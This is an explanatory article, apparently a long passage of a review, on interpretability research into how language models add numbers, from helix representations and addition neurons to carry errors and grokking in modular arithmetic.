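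On a plot of the scores of all possible answers in numerical order, a preference for even numbers looks like a wave with period 2, while a preference for numbers around 108 looks like a much longer wave. Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the waves with periods of about 10 or less or the longer ones, treating attention and the neurons separately.

| Removed waves | Removed from | Sums correct |
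|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.7% |
| Long | Attention | 99.1% |
| Long | Neurons | 35.9% |
| Long | Both | 5.9% |
| Short | Attention | 78.4% |
| Short | Neurons | 98.1% |
| Short | Both | 27.1% |

The model's wrong answers show that the long waves contribute the rough size of the answer and the short waves contribute the last digit. Without the neurons' long waves, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without attention's short waves, it was off by less than 6. Anthropic's researchers later found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

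Zhou and colleagues also report that every wrong answer they collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was off by a multiple of 10, and suggest that these models use circles too. These errors are weak evidence for that, because a missed carry from the units also makes an answer off by 10.

The circles come from training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on sums alone, starting from random parameters, it developed no circles and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version of GPT-2 trained the same way reached 54.0%. When the researchers gave it the number representations from a model trained on text, it got every test sum right in all five runs. Training on text thus gives a model a representation of numbers that suits addition, which a model trained only on sums may not find.

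### The missing multiplication

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for circles in three models that had no extra training on sums: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave them all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. They found circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and also a straight line along which numbers lie in order of size. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so they call the whole representation a helix. It has one coordinate for the line and two for each circle:

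n, cos(2πn/2), sin(2πn/2), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), …, cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100)

To test whether GPT-J uses these nine coordinates, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and then restored the original number's activation. At the best layer, restoring the real activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Restoring a version rebuilt from the nine coordinates raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a version rebuilt from a polynomial with the same number of terms. To check that the helix formula wasn't simply flexible enough to fit anything, they also fitted it to the numbers in scrambled order. Restoring that version had no useful effect.

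"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices that encode the two numbers to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix of the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers.

We still don't know the central step, which is how the neurons turn two helices into the helix of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network uses the identity for cos(a + b), but say they couldn't isolate this calculation in the model. The title of their paper therefore goes further than the evidence. The experiments establish that GPT-J has the inputs and the output of a rotation, but there are other ways to compute that output from those inputs. The helix also doesn't fully describe how the model represents numbers in general.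 For three of the five other tasks they tried, including whole-number division by 5, it recovered less of the effect than a standard statistical summary of the same size.

### One addition module for numbers, weekdays and months

Goodfire's explainer accompanies *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which examines this step in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers found that when Llama is asked a question such as "What month is six months after August?", it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does not turn six steps from August on a circle, though that would be a natural method because it represents the months on a circle with twelve positions.

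They established this by swapping a small part of the activation at the last position between prompts, choosing the part for its effect on the answer. When they inserted the part from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February, about as often as it answers questions about months correctly without a swap. When they swapped from questions about months into sums, Llama gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114 for 14. The swap never made the name of a month more likely. Questions whose answer was March produced different numbers depending on whether the total was 3 or 15. A circle of twelve months couldn't have distinguished those totals, so Llama must have represented the ordinary sum.

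The addition takes place in layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 important neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%. These 28 include all the neurons that matter for months and weekdays, and all but one of those that matter for the hours of the day.

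The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group adds on its own circle, and the groups work in parallel. To find the time four hours after 18:00, the neurons with period 5 together move the activation to position 2 on their circle, because 22 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. Those with period 2 move it to position 0, because 22 is even. The group with period 2 has two neurons, one of which fires when an even and an odd number add up to an odd one. When the researchers switched off only these two, some of the probability moved from the right answer to the neighbouring numbers.

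These neurons could also supply the multiplication that the identity needs. Each neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums of the activation and multiplies them together, whereas a neuron in GPT-J computes only one. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum mostly depends on the starting month, day or hour and the other on how far to count forward. In one neuron, for example, the first sum responds to hours divisible by 5, such as 15:00, and the second to counting forward by 1, 6 or 11 hours. This separation is close to what a product such as cos a cos b requires, though Feucht and colleagues don't show that the neurons calculate exactly those products. In ordinary addition, both weighted sums in every neuron respond to both numbers.

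Llama does much worse at the last step, converting the total back into a month. It answered every month question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% when the total was larger. It may add 10 and 20 correctly but still fail to name the month twenty months after October. Even for month questions it got wrong, a swap into a sum produced the right total 63% of the time. Feucht and colleagues didn't investigate how the conversion works.

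They also changed Llama's answers by moving the total on the circles directly. Moving it from 7 to 6, for example, changed the answer from July to June. To do this, they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and a network can respond to such extreme values in ways it never would in normal use. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The set of 28 neurons also seems to be missing some neurons with long periods, because the remaining errors were mostly in sums of two large numbers.

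The reuse is good evidence of a general procedure, because memorising common sums would not explain why the same neurons handle August and 8. But Feucht and colleagues studied one model, and Juan and colleagues found that another differs from it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions in the activation that best match circles accounted for about 84% of the effect of swapping a whole answer, compared with 23% in Google's Gemma 4 12B. Moving the answer along the circles gave the intended number 52% of the time in Llama but only about 5% of the time in Gemma. Both models have circles, but in Gemma they don't carry most of the information that determines the answer.

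### Separate neurons for each digit

Gemma also writes its answers one digit at a time, but Juan and colleagues found that it works out both digits of a two-digit sum before it writes the first. They took the activation just before the model starts its answer and divided the important part into the directions that determine the next digit and those that have little immediate effect. They set the first group to values from a sum that equals 52 and the second group to values from a sum that equals 57. Gemma wrote a 5, the first digit of both sums, and then in 69% of cases a 7. An experiment that measured only the next token would have missed the second group's effect.

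Llama 3 writes up to three digits as a single token, but there is evidence that it handles the digits separately. *Modular Arithmetic* searched for neurons that respond to particular pairs of digits, such as 7 + 1 in the units column. The researchers found different groups for units, tens and hundreds, and swapped one group at a time between two sums. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so replacing the units neurons in the first sum with those from the second should change the first answer to 573. The table shows how often such swaps produced exactly the predicted answer.

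| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

When a swap changed anything, it mostly changed the intended digit. But many swaps failed, especially in the largest model, and the researchers had chosen the cut-off for group membership that gave the best results. The groups are also large, covering an average of 60% of the neurons in a layer in Llama 3 8B, so they probably include many neurons that respond to a digit without helping to add it.

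The method resembles long addition in treating each column separately, but the model handles all the columns at the same time, and the sums in these experiments had no carries. To test whether the units neurons also hold the carry, the researchers took them from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and inserted them into 347 + 231, which makes 578. If they did hold the carry, the answer should have been 582. The swap made 572 much more likely than 582, so it changed the units digit without adding the carry. Some other part of the network must handle carries, because without them, adding each column separately gives the wrong answer whenever a column sums to 10 or more.

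### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether Llama 3 models use the same neurons when a problem appears in symbols, as a short story, or as Python code. The models' accuracy depended on the form. Llama 3 8B solved 75% of a set of multiplications in symbols, 65% as short stories and 97% in code, so it might have had separate mechanisms for the three forms.

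The researchers identified the most important neurons for each form separately, using a method similar to that of Nikankin and colleagues, and selected those that appeared on all three lists. Setting these shared neurons to their average values made the model much worse at arithmetic in every form, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. When the researchers left the shared neurons unchanged and set the others in the later layers to their averages, the model could still add and subtract almost as well as before.

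Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different states of one shared mechanism.

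The 97% figure is less surprising than it seems, because the copied activations came from a run that had reached the right answer with the same numbers, and these neurons raise the answer's score. Copying them may have just supplied a finished answer. The experiment does show that the neurons represent an answer in much the same way whether the problem came as symbols, words or code, which a separate mechanism for each form wouldn't explain. It doesn't show what went wrong in the failed runs, and the fault may well lie in earlier layers that extract the numbers from the text.

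Naganna and colleagues also labelled the shared neurons by the patterns they responded to. On average, only 31% had exactly the same labels in all three forms, though 54% did for addition. Many neurons had several labels, and the average overlap between any two forms was 75%. The neurons thus keep roughly the same role, but a description such as "fires when the answer is between 150 and 180" may not hold in every form.

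Juan and colleagues found a similar result with pictures when they showed Gemma 4 12B the same sums as text and as images. The directions that carried the answer in one form worked only about half as well in the other, but 91% as well after a single rotation and change of scale. Gemma therefore arranges numbers in nearly the same way for text and images but stores them in different directions of the activation.

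### Do these accounts conflict?

These papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron that fires when the answer leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5 as a heuristic neuron. The same neuron could belong to the circle with period 5, and because such answers all end in 4 or 9, it also helps to determine the units digit. *Modular Arithmetic* suggests that heuristic neurons may be parts of the digit groups, based on a small, informal check of neurons in those groups. One in the units group fired for even answers and one in the hundreds group fired for answers from 900 to 999, both of which are typical heuristics.

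The studies report different numbers of neurons (28 in a single layer, 200 in each of 16 layers, and more than half of a layer), but they also counted different things. Feucht and colleagues counted the neurons in layer 18 that produce the sum. Nikankin and colleagues also included neurons in later layers, which may help convert a sum into a token. The digit groups include any neuron whose activation depends clearly enough on a column's digits.

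The main disagreement is about how the neurons are organised. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes an unordered collection of neurons, each of which makes some answers more likely independently of the rest. Feucht and colleagues describe groups of neurons, with each group solving its own small addition problem. Removing neurons can't easily decide between these accounts, because both predict that the model will lose only some of its accuracy. The swaps between sums and months are a better test, because only the organised account predicts which number the model will give. For small numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence therefore favours organised groups. In Gemma 4 12B, where circles explain much less, the question is open.

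Many partial rules together can amount to an algorithm. Suppose one set of neurons always estimates the sum to within 4 in either direction, and another always gets the sum's last digit right. The estimate leaves nine consecutive candidates, all with different last digits, so only one can fit. Together the two sets guarantee the right answer, so this is calculation even though it looks nothing like long addition. A collection of rules is an algorithm, rather than a substitute for one, if each rule covers every case and the rules together always leave exactly one answer.

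The neurons in these models don't quite meet that standard. Some fail to fire when they should, and Llama 3.1 8B gets 2% or 3% of sums of two numbers up to 100 wrong. The model could still be using a sound method but making mistakes in carrying it out. The method would be sound if the model added by rotating around circles, because rotation is exact for every pair of numbers. A collection of ranges and digit patterns learned piece by piece isn't guaranteed to be exact for every pair.

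Even a perfect version of this mechanism would work only for a limited range of numbers. None of these studies found a step that repeats from column to column, as in long addition, and nearly all used sums with answers below 1,000. The addition module in Llama 3.1 8B is therefore at best like a calculator with a three-digit display. To add longer numbers, a model has to do many such additions in a row and carry correctly between them.

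## How can approximate parts give an exact answer?

A model can get an exact sum by combining an estimate of the sum's size with its exact last digit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The paper's main example is 36 + 59.

### Two paths to 95

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The Anthropic researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate Haiku's neurons with 30 million simpler units, called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers could trace which features activated which others to produce the answer.

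Two chains of features led to 95. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. In the second, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activated features for sums that end in 5. The researchers compare this kind of feature to an entry in a lookup table, because Haiku, like many people, has memorised single-digit sums.

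The network needs such entries because no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the digits. A feature of this kind fires when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. If it fired for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two sums contain the same four digits. The network therefore has to detect particular pairs of digits first.

If Haiku picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate of 92, it gets the correct answer, 95, even though the estimate is off by 3. An estimate of 89 would have given 85, which is wrong. The process can therefore produce an exact answer using an approximate estimate of size.

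The last-digit chain gives a 5 for both 85 and 95, so the size estimate has to determine whether the tens digit is 8 or 9, which is the difference the carry makes. On this account, Haiku gets the effect of a carry without computing it separately.

To check that Haiku uses both chains, Anthropic's researchers reversed the activity of selected features. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the rest of the last-digit chain weakened, the size chain stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91. Adding the remaining last digit to itself would explain the 8 in the first answer, but it would predict 92 for the second. Suppressing the size features weakened the size chain but didn't affect the last-digit chain.

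The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In one example, Haiku had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not explain the feature's effect on the predicted year.

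Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The interventions are strong evidence that the two chains exist, but other parts of Haiku may also contribute to the answer, 95.

### Haiku's explanation of its own method

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. They also traced the features behind the 95 in this conversation and found the same ones as before.

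Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the way Haiku learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, where people describe the school method, but it learned to add through whatever parameter changes made its answers more accurate. Neither process required its explanation to match the way it adds.

Haiku's reply therefore correctly explains how to add 36 and 59, but it is poor evidence of how Haiku added them. Haiku might well follow the school method if it wrote out the steps before answering, so the mismatch doesn't show that it can't use that method.

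### Rounding down to a carry

A rough estimate can be enough to determine a two-digit sum exactly, but in longer sums the carry into a column can depend on every column to its right. *The Shape of Addition* examines how Alibaba's Qwen3-4B handles these carries. The researchers gave the model 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, told it to output only a number, and recorded its activations as it wrote each digit. They stopped each run at the first wrong digit so that no recorded mistake could result from an earlier one.

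They analyse these sums with a quantity called the carry potential. For any column, it is the total of everything to the right, measured in units of that column. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding this down gives the carry, 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 6, and the full answer is 651. In general, if r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after that, and so on, the potential is

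Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Rounding the true potential down always gives the right carry, for numbers of any length. The paper's hypothesis is that the model has only an inaccurate estimate of Φ and rounds that down instead. It treats the inaccuracy as random noise that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If d is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

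Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ)

Here Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lands more than z standard deviations above its average. The first term is the chance that the estimate falls below the whole number it should round down to, and the second is the chance that it reaches the next whole number.

Suppose σ is 0.1. A potential of 1.51 falls below 1 only if the estimate is off by more than five standard deviations, which happens about once in six million cases. With a potential of 1.05, the same noise pushes it below 1 about 31% of the time, because an error of half a standard deviation is enough.

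The paper gives an example of such a mistake in the sum 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401, which equals 1315288899060. The model wrote 131528 correctly and then a 9 instead of an 8. The digits in that column are 7, 9 and 2, which add up to 18. The six-digit endings to the right of that column add up to 899,060, so the potential is 0.899 and the carry is 0. The 9 would have been correct if the potential had reached 1.

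Qwen3-4B's errors mostly occur where the hypothesis predicts. They are common when the potential is close to a whole number and rare when it is about halfway between two. The best-fitting curve has a σ of about 0.05 and accounts for 80% of the variation in the error rate, although the fit includes only off-by-one errors and excludes potentials with few examples. At the position the researchers studied most closely, 93% of wrong digits were off by one. They found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 3 4B, with slightly worse fits. The pattern also agrees with the close carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in frontier models.

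The fitted noise rises to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. The table gives the resulting chance of a wrong carry, calculated from the formula.

| Carry potential | Three numbers (σ = 0.05) | Four numbers (σ = 0.12) | Five numbers (σ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | Almost zero | 0.003% | 4.6% |
| 1.20 | 0.003% | 4.8% | 21% |
| 1.05 | 16% | 34% | 42% |

With five numbers, even the safest potentials are no longer safe.

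The curve predicts where errors occur better than how many occur. Averaged over all potentials, noise of 0.05 would make about 4% of the carries wrong. A model with that error rate would get roughly two thirds of ten-digit answers entirely right, but Qwen3-4B got 28.1% right in a later experiment on the same kind of sum. Either something else must be adding errors, or the noise is larger in some sums than in others.

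"Noise" is also a loose term here. The researchers always took the model's most likely token, so the same sum should produce the same mistake every time. The inaccuracy must depend on the digits in a way nobody has yet described. The paper suggests that the model's attention is spread over too many digits and that its activations have limited precision, but it doesn't isolate either cause. Bolton and colleagues found that the hypothesis also fails for multiplication.

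### Finding the right digit behind a wrong one

A model's activations can contain the correct answer even when it outputs a wrong one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained one probe to read the answer a model was about to give and another to read the correct answer. Probes could also predict whether the first digit of the model's answer would be correct.

*The Shape of Addition* extends this to digits in the middle of an answer. In Qwen3-4B's last layer, a probe could read the digit the model was about to write with 98.8% accuracy and the correct digit with 94.9% accuracy. The second figure overstates how well the probe could find the correct digit when the model was wrong, because it includes sums the model got right, where the two digits are the same. Replacing the model's digits with those from a similar probe gives a better measure. This corrected 32% of the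 wrong digits, so the correct digit was readable in about a third of the errors, but it also spoiled about 2% of the right ones.

The arrangement of the activations helps explain how both digits can be present. The researchers mapped the last-layer activations and found ten clusters, one for each digit, each with a separate strand for every possible carry. Activations for wrong answers mostly lay in the gaps between neighbouring clusters. An activation between the clusters for 8 and 9 contains some evidence for both digits, and a probe trained on correct answers may place the boundary between them more accurately than the model does.

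The researchers also pushed activations along the line from one cluster to the next. For a sum with a potential of 1.96, where the model had written 5 instead of 4, a push of about 0.1 was enough to correct the digit. For a sum with a potential of 1.62, where the model had correctly written 4, changing the answer to 5 took a push of about 0.5. This confirms that decisions are closer when the potential is near a whole number. It is weaker evidence of how the model estimates the potential, because the researchers intervened just before the network converts its activation into scores. At that point, moving an activation towards the cluster for 5 is almost the same as raising the score of 5.

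They then built a method for correcting mistakes while the model writes. One probe reads the last digit of the column's total, another reads the potential, and a program checks whether the model's digit is consistent with both. For example, if the total ends in 5 and the potential is 1.5, the digit should be 6, so the program replaces a 7 with a 6. If the potential is 1.95, the program keeps the 7, because the estimate is close enough to 2 (within 0.1) that a carry of 2 is also plausible.

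This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6% and the share of fully correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. Without the tolerance of 0.1, the method corrected more of the wrong digits but made so many right ones wrong that only 23.2% of answers were fully correct. The probe's estimate of the potential is evidently noisy too.

Qwen3-4B adds the digits within a column quite well and has most of its difficulty with the carry. In a test without the tolerance, 86.7% of digits were correct when the probes supplied both the column total and the carry. Using the true column total instead of the probe's raised this to 90.5%, while using the true carry instead of the probe's raised it to 96.0%.

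The paper concludes that the correct signal remains intact inside the model and that the mistake comes from rounding it. That seems true of some errors, but the correction method failed to fix about 70% of the wrong digits, so in many cases either the estimate itself was wrong or the probes couldn't read it.

### How far ahead does a model look?

An estimate of the potential can also be wrong because it leaves out part of the sum. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue that models use only the next column to the right to predict a carry. They mainly studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small models that write one digit at a time.

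Such a model can get the first digit of 147 + 293 right because the tens digits add up to 13, which guarantees a carry. In 147 + 255 they add up to 9, so the model has to guess whether there is a carry. Baeumel and colleagues assume that it guesses right half the time.

The researchers built sets of 100 sums for the different situations. Both models usually got the first digit right when the tens digits alone determined whether there was a carry into the hundreds. They did much worse when the tens digits added up to 9, both with a carry from the units, as in 246 + 155, and without one, as in 256 + 142. The researchers also trained probes on the activations from which the models produced the first digit. At every layer, these probes predicted the units digit of the answer with less than 24% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. They predicted the tens digit considerably better.

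Baeumel and colleagues calculate that their heuristic would get the first digit right in 97.4% of sums. With no solved example in the prompt, Gemma got 97.1% right and Mistral 94.6%. The near-perfect match with Gemma is partly an accident, because the calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common total, occurring 10% of the time. Guessing whenever the total is 9 would give 95% accuracy, which fits Mistral well but is too low for Gemma. For sums of four numbers, the same correction lowers the predicted accuracy from 88% to 85%. The specially built sums and the probes are better evidence for a short look-ahead than the overall scores.

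Llama 3 8B writes up to three digits as one token, so Baeumel and colleagues tested it on six-digit numbers. In 111,382 + 111,634, it has to write 223 before 016, and the carry that turns 222 into 223 starts in the tens column. Llama's accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply on sums like this. It seems to predict the carry using only the first digit position of the next token, although it has to work out all the digits within a token at once.

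This may explain why *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports a very different result. Its probes detected carries at all three positions of three-digit sums with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19. A model that writes a three-digit answer as one token must work out every carry before it writes anything. Baeumel and colleagues' probes could also read every digit of such answers from Llama.

Baeumel and colleagues didn't test larger models, and newer ones may look further ahead. Google's Gemma 4 12B, for example, works out both digits of a two-digit sum before it writes the first.

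A short look-ahead and a noisy potential are harder to tell apart than they seem, because both cause mistakes when the potential is near a whole number. Looking one column ahead amounts to keeping only the first term of the potential. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, the full potential is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, which rounds down to 1, but the first term alone rounds down to 0.

If a model adding three numbers used the exact value of the next column and an average value for everything further right, its estimates of the potential for random digits would have a standard deviation of 0.05 around the true values. The noise fitted to Qwen3-4B has the same standard deviation, so the errors in sums of three numbers could come from a short look-ahead, from noise, or from both. For four and five numbers, the look-ahead would account for a standard deviation of only about 0.06, well below the fitted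 0.12 and 0.25, so a one-column look-ahead can't be the only problem there.

### What digital circuits do differently

A pocket calculator also runs on continuous quantities, yet its answers are exact. The voltages in its circuits can take any value within a range and are never perfectly steady. MIT's lecture slides *The Digital Abstraction* (2023) explain that a digital system tolerates noise by representing each symbol as a range of voltages. In an example from the University of Washington's *What is digital hardware?*, a voltage below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and one above 2.0 volts counts as 1.

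Circuits are reliable because their designers keep signals away from the threshold. Course slides on edX describe a system in which voltages between 2 and 3 volts are a "forbidden region", and components have to meet stricter voltage limits when sending than when receiving. If a component has to send at least 4 volts for a 1, and the next one accepts anything above 3 volts as a 1, noise of less than 1 volt has no effect. The receiving component also sends out a fresh voltage, so the noise doesn't build up from one step to the next. The University of Washington's *Paradigms underlying digital computation* describes the voltages as huge compared with the noise and restored at every logical step.

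The carry potential has no forbidden region, because potentials of 0.99 and 1.00 both occur in ordinary sums and require different carries. The gap also shrinks as numbers get longer. The highest potential below 1 is 0.9 with one column to the right, 0.99 with two, and 0.999999999 with nine. Any fixed amount of noise will therefore cause errors in some sums, and a network that rounds the whole potential in one step needs ten times the precision for every extra digit.

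Long addition avoids this problem by working out the carry after each column. The total of a column is a whole number, so the gap between 9 and 10 stays the same however long the numbers are. This is a form of restoration, because each column passes a clean 0 or 1 to the next. But the columns have to be done in order, and a single forward pass has only a fixed number of layers for doing them.

Language models restore the signal at one point, when the program around the network picks a token. The next forward pass then starts from a definite digit, such as 8, rather than a value between 8 and 9. But this helps little with carries when the model writes the answer from left to right, because carries come from columns further right, which the model has not yet written.

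Training may also widen the gaps inside a network. *The Shape of Addition* compares two versions of a small transformer that other researchers had trained only on arithmetic. In the incompletely trained version, activations formed continuous bridges between the clusters for neighbouring digits, and errors again peaked near whole-number potentials. The clusters were more isolated in the fully trained version. These gaps could work like a circuit's forbidden region, though the paper doesn't show how the network produces them or whether they would persist with longer numbers.

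## Can training on examples produce an exact procedure?

A network can learn an exact procedure only if some setting of its parameters carries out that procedure and training finds that setting. Transformers easily meet the first condition for addition, but the second is much harder to meet.

### What a transformer can represent

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) presented RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations pick out positions in the text and average the values there, as attention does, while others work on each position separately, as the neurons do. A RASP program shows how many layers a transformer needs to do the same job. The language has no loops that run until a job is finished, because a transformer can't repeat its layers as often as an input requires.

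Long addition is a loop of this kind, with one round per column, but an exact method can also work without a loop. To determine whether a column receives a carry, a network can find the nearest column to its right that doesn't add up to 9 and check whether that column's total is 10 or more. This works because columns that add up to 9 only pass on a carry they receive. The network can run this search for all columns at once, so longer numbers don't require more layers.

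Feng, Yang and colleagues proved in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) that transformers with a fixed number of layers can add and multiply, writing the answer one token at a time. The required layer size depends on precision, the number of bits the network uses for each internal number.

| Task | Size needed at standard precision | Size needed at low precision |
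|---|---|---|
| Adding two n-digit numbers | Fixed | Grows at most with n² |
| Adding a list of numbers | Fixed | Outgrows every polynomial |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | Grows at most with n² | Outgrows every polynomial |

Low precision here means a small, fixed number of bits, such as 4 or 8. At standard precision, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and Feng and colleagues treat 32 bits as suitable for inputs of about 100,000 tokens.

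Precision matters because column totals can be large. When a network adds two numbers, no column totals more than 19. When it adds a thousand numbers, a column can total 9,000, but 8 bits can distinguish only 256 values, so the network has to spread the total over many neurons.

The theorems show only that suitable parameters exist. They also don't provide one network that works for every length, because either the precision or the size has to grow as the numbers get longer. But they make it unlikely that an inability to represent addition is why transformers fail at hundred-digit sums.

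### Memorising first and generalising later

The best-known case in which training finds an exact rule is modular addition, where the count restarts from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 97, 60 + 50 = 13. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small two-layer transformers on a random part of the table for modular addition or a similar operation, then tested them on the rest. They compare filling in the missing entries to solving a Sudoku. Each number had its own token, with no digits, so a network could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations.

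In their most striking example, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 adjustments to its parameters. It improved very little on the other half until about 100,000 adjustments, and it needed almost a million to become nearly perfect there. The researchers named this late improvement grokking.

Grokking doesn't always happen. The networks never generalised on one more complicated operation, x³ + xy² + y, within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which used 20% of the 9,409 sums with a modulus of 97 for training, notes that the delay before generalising disappears when the training share is larger. Power and colleagues also found that weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters towards zero, more than halved the number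 of examples needed compared with most other training methods.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums with a modulus of 113. It soon memorised them, and after about 10,000 passes through the training set it also got nearly all the other sums right. It added by rotation, using five circles. To choose an answer, it gave each candidate c a score close to a weighted version of this sum:

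score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On any single circle, some wrong answer is only 1/113 of a turn away and has a cosine of 0.998, so a little noise could put it ahead. But a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far off on others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5, while the answer one too high scores −1.97.

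Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing the five key frequencies reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. Replacing the network's scores with a fitted version of the formula reduced the test loss from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005. The network was therefore carrying out an exact method, with noise too small to matter.

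They also tracked how the method developed. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the rotation method alongside the memorised answers, and finally weight decay removed those answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only in this last phase, when the rotation method already existed. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network didn't grok. Weight decay penalises large parameters, and the rotation method presumably fits the examples with smaller ones, which helps to explain why training would replace a memorised table that already fits the data.

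Early in training, a network can behave like a fixed method of comparing new inputs with its examples, which theorists call the kernel regime. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that a broad class of learners in this regime can't learn modular addition unless they see a fixed share of the whole addition table. Networks that leave the regime can generalise from far fewer sums. Marcus's older complaint that neural networks are "generalizing by similarity" therefore fairly describes the early stage of training, but not the later one.

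### One method or several?

Other researchers found networks that seemed to average the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of rotating from one number by the other. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

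Under the exact theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together determine any whole number below 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split like this, but neurons can do something similar. Each neuron fires when the answer lies in a certain region of its circle, and with enough circles, only the right answer fits all the regions well.

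McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks of one to four layers on many moduli. In most settings, they could replace the neurons' activity with fitted sine waves and the networks still got every answer right, although the deeper layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. They also proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four randomly chosen circles have at least a 50% chance of separating the right answer from every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus of a million, twelve circles are enough.

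Whether the algorithm is universal depends on how abstractly one describes it. Two networks that narrow down the answer with several circles may compute the positions on those circles differently. McCracken and colleagues also offer only a conjecture about the wider family of operations known as groups.

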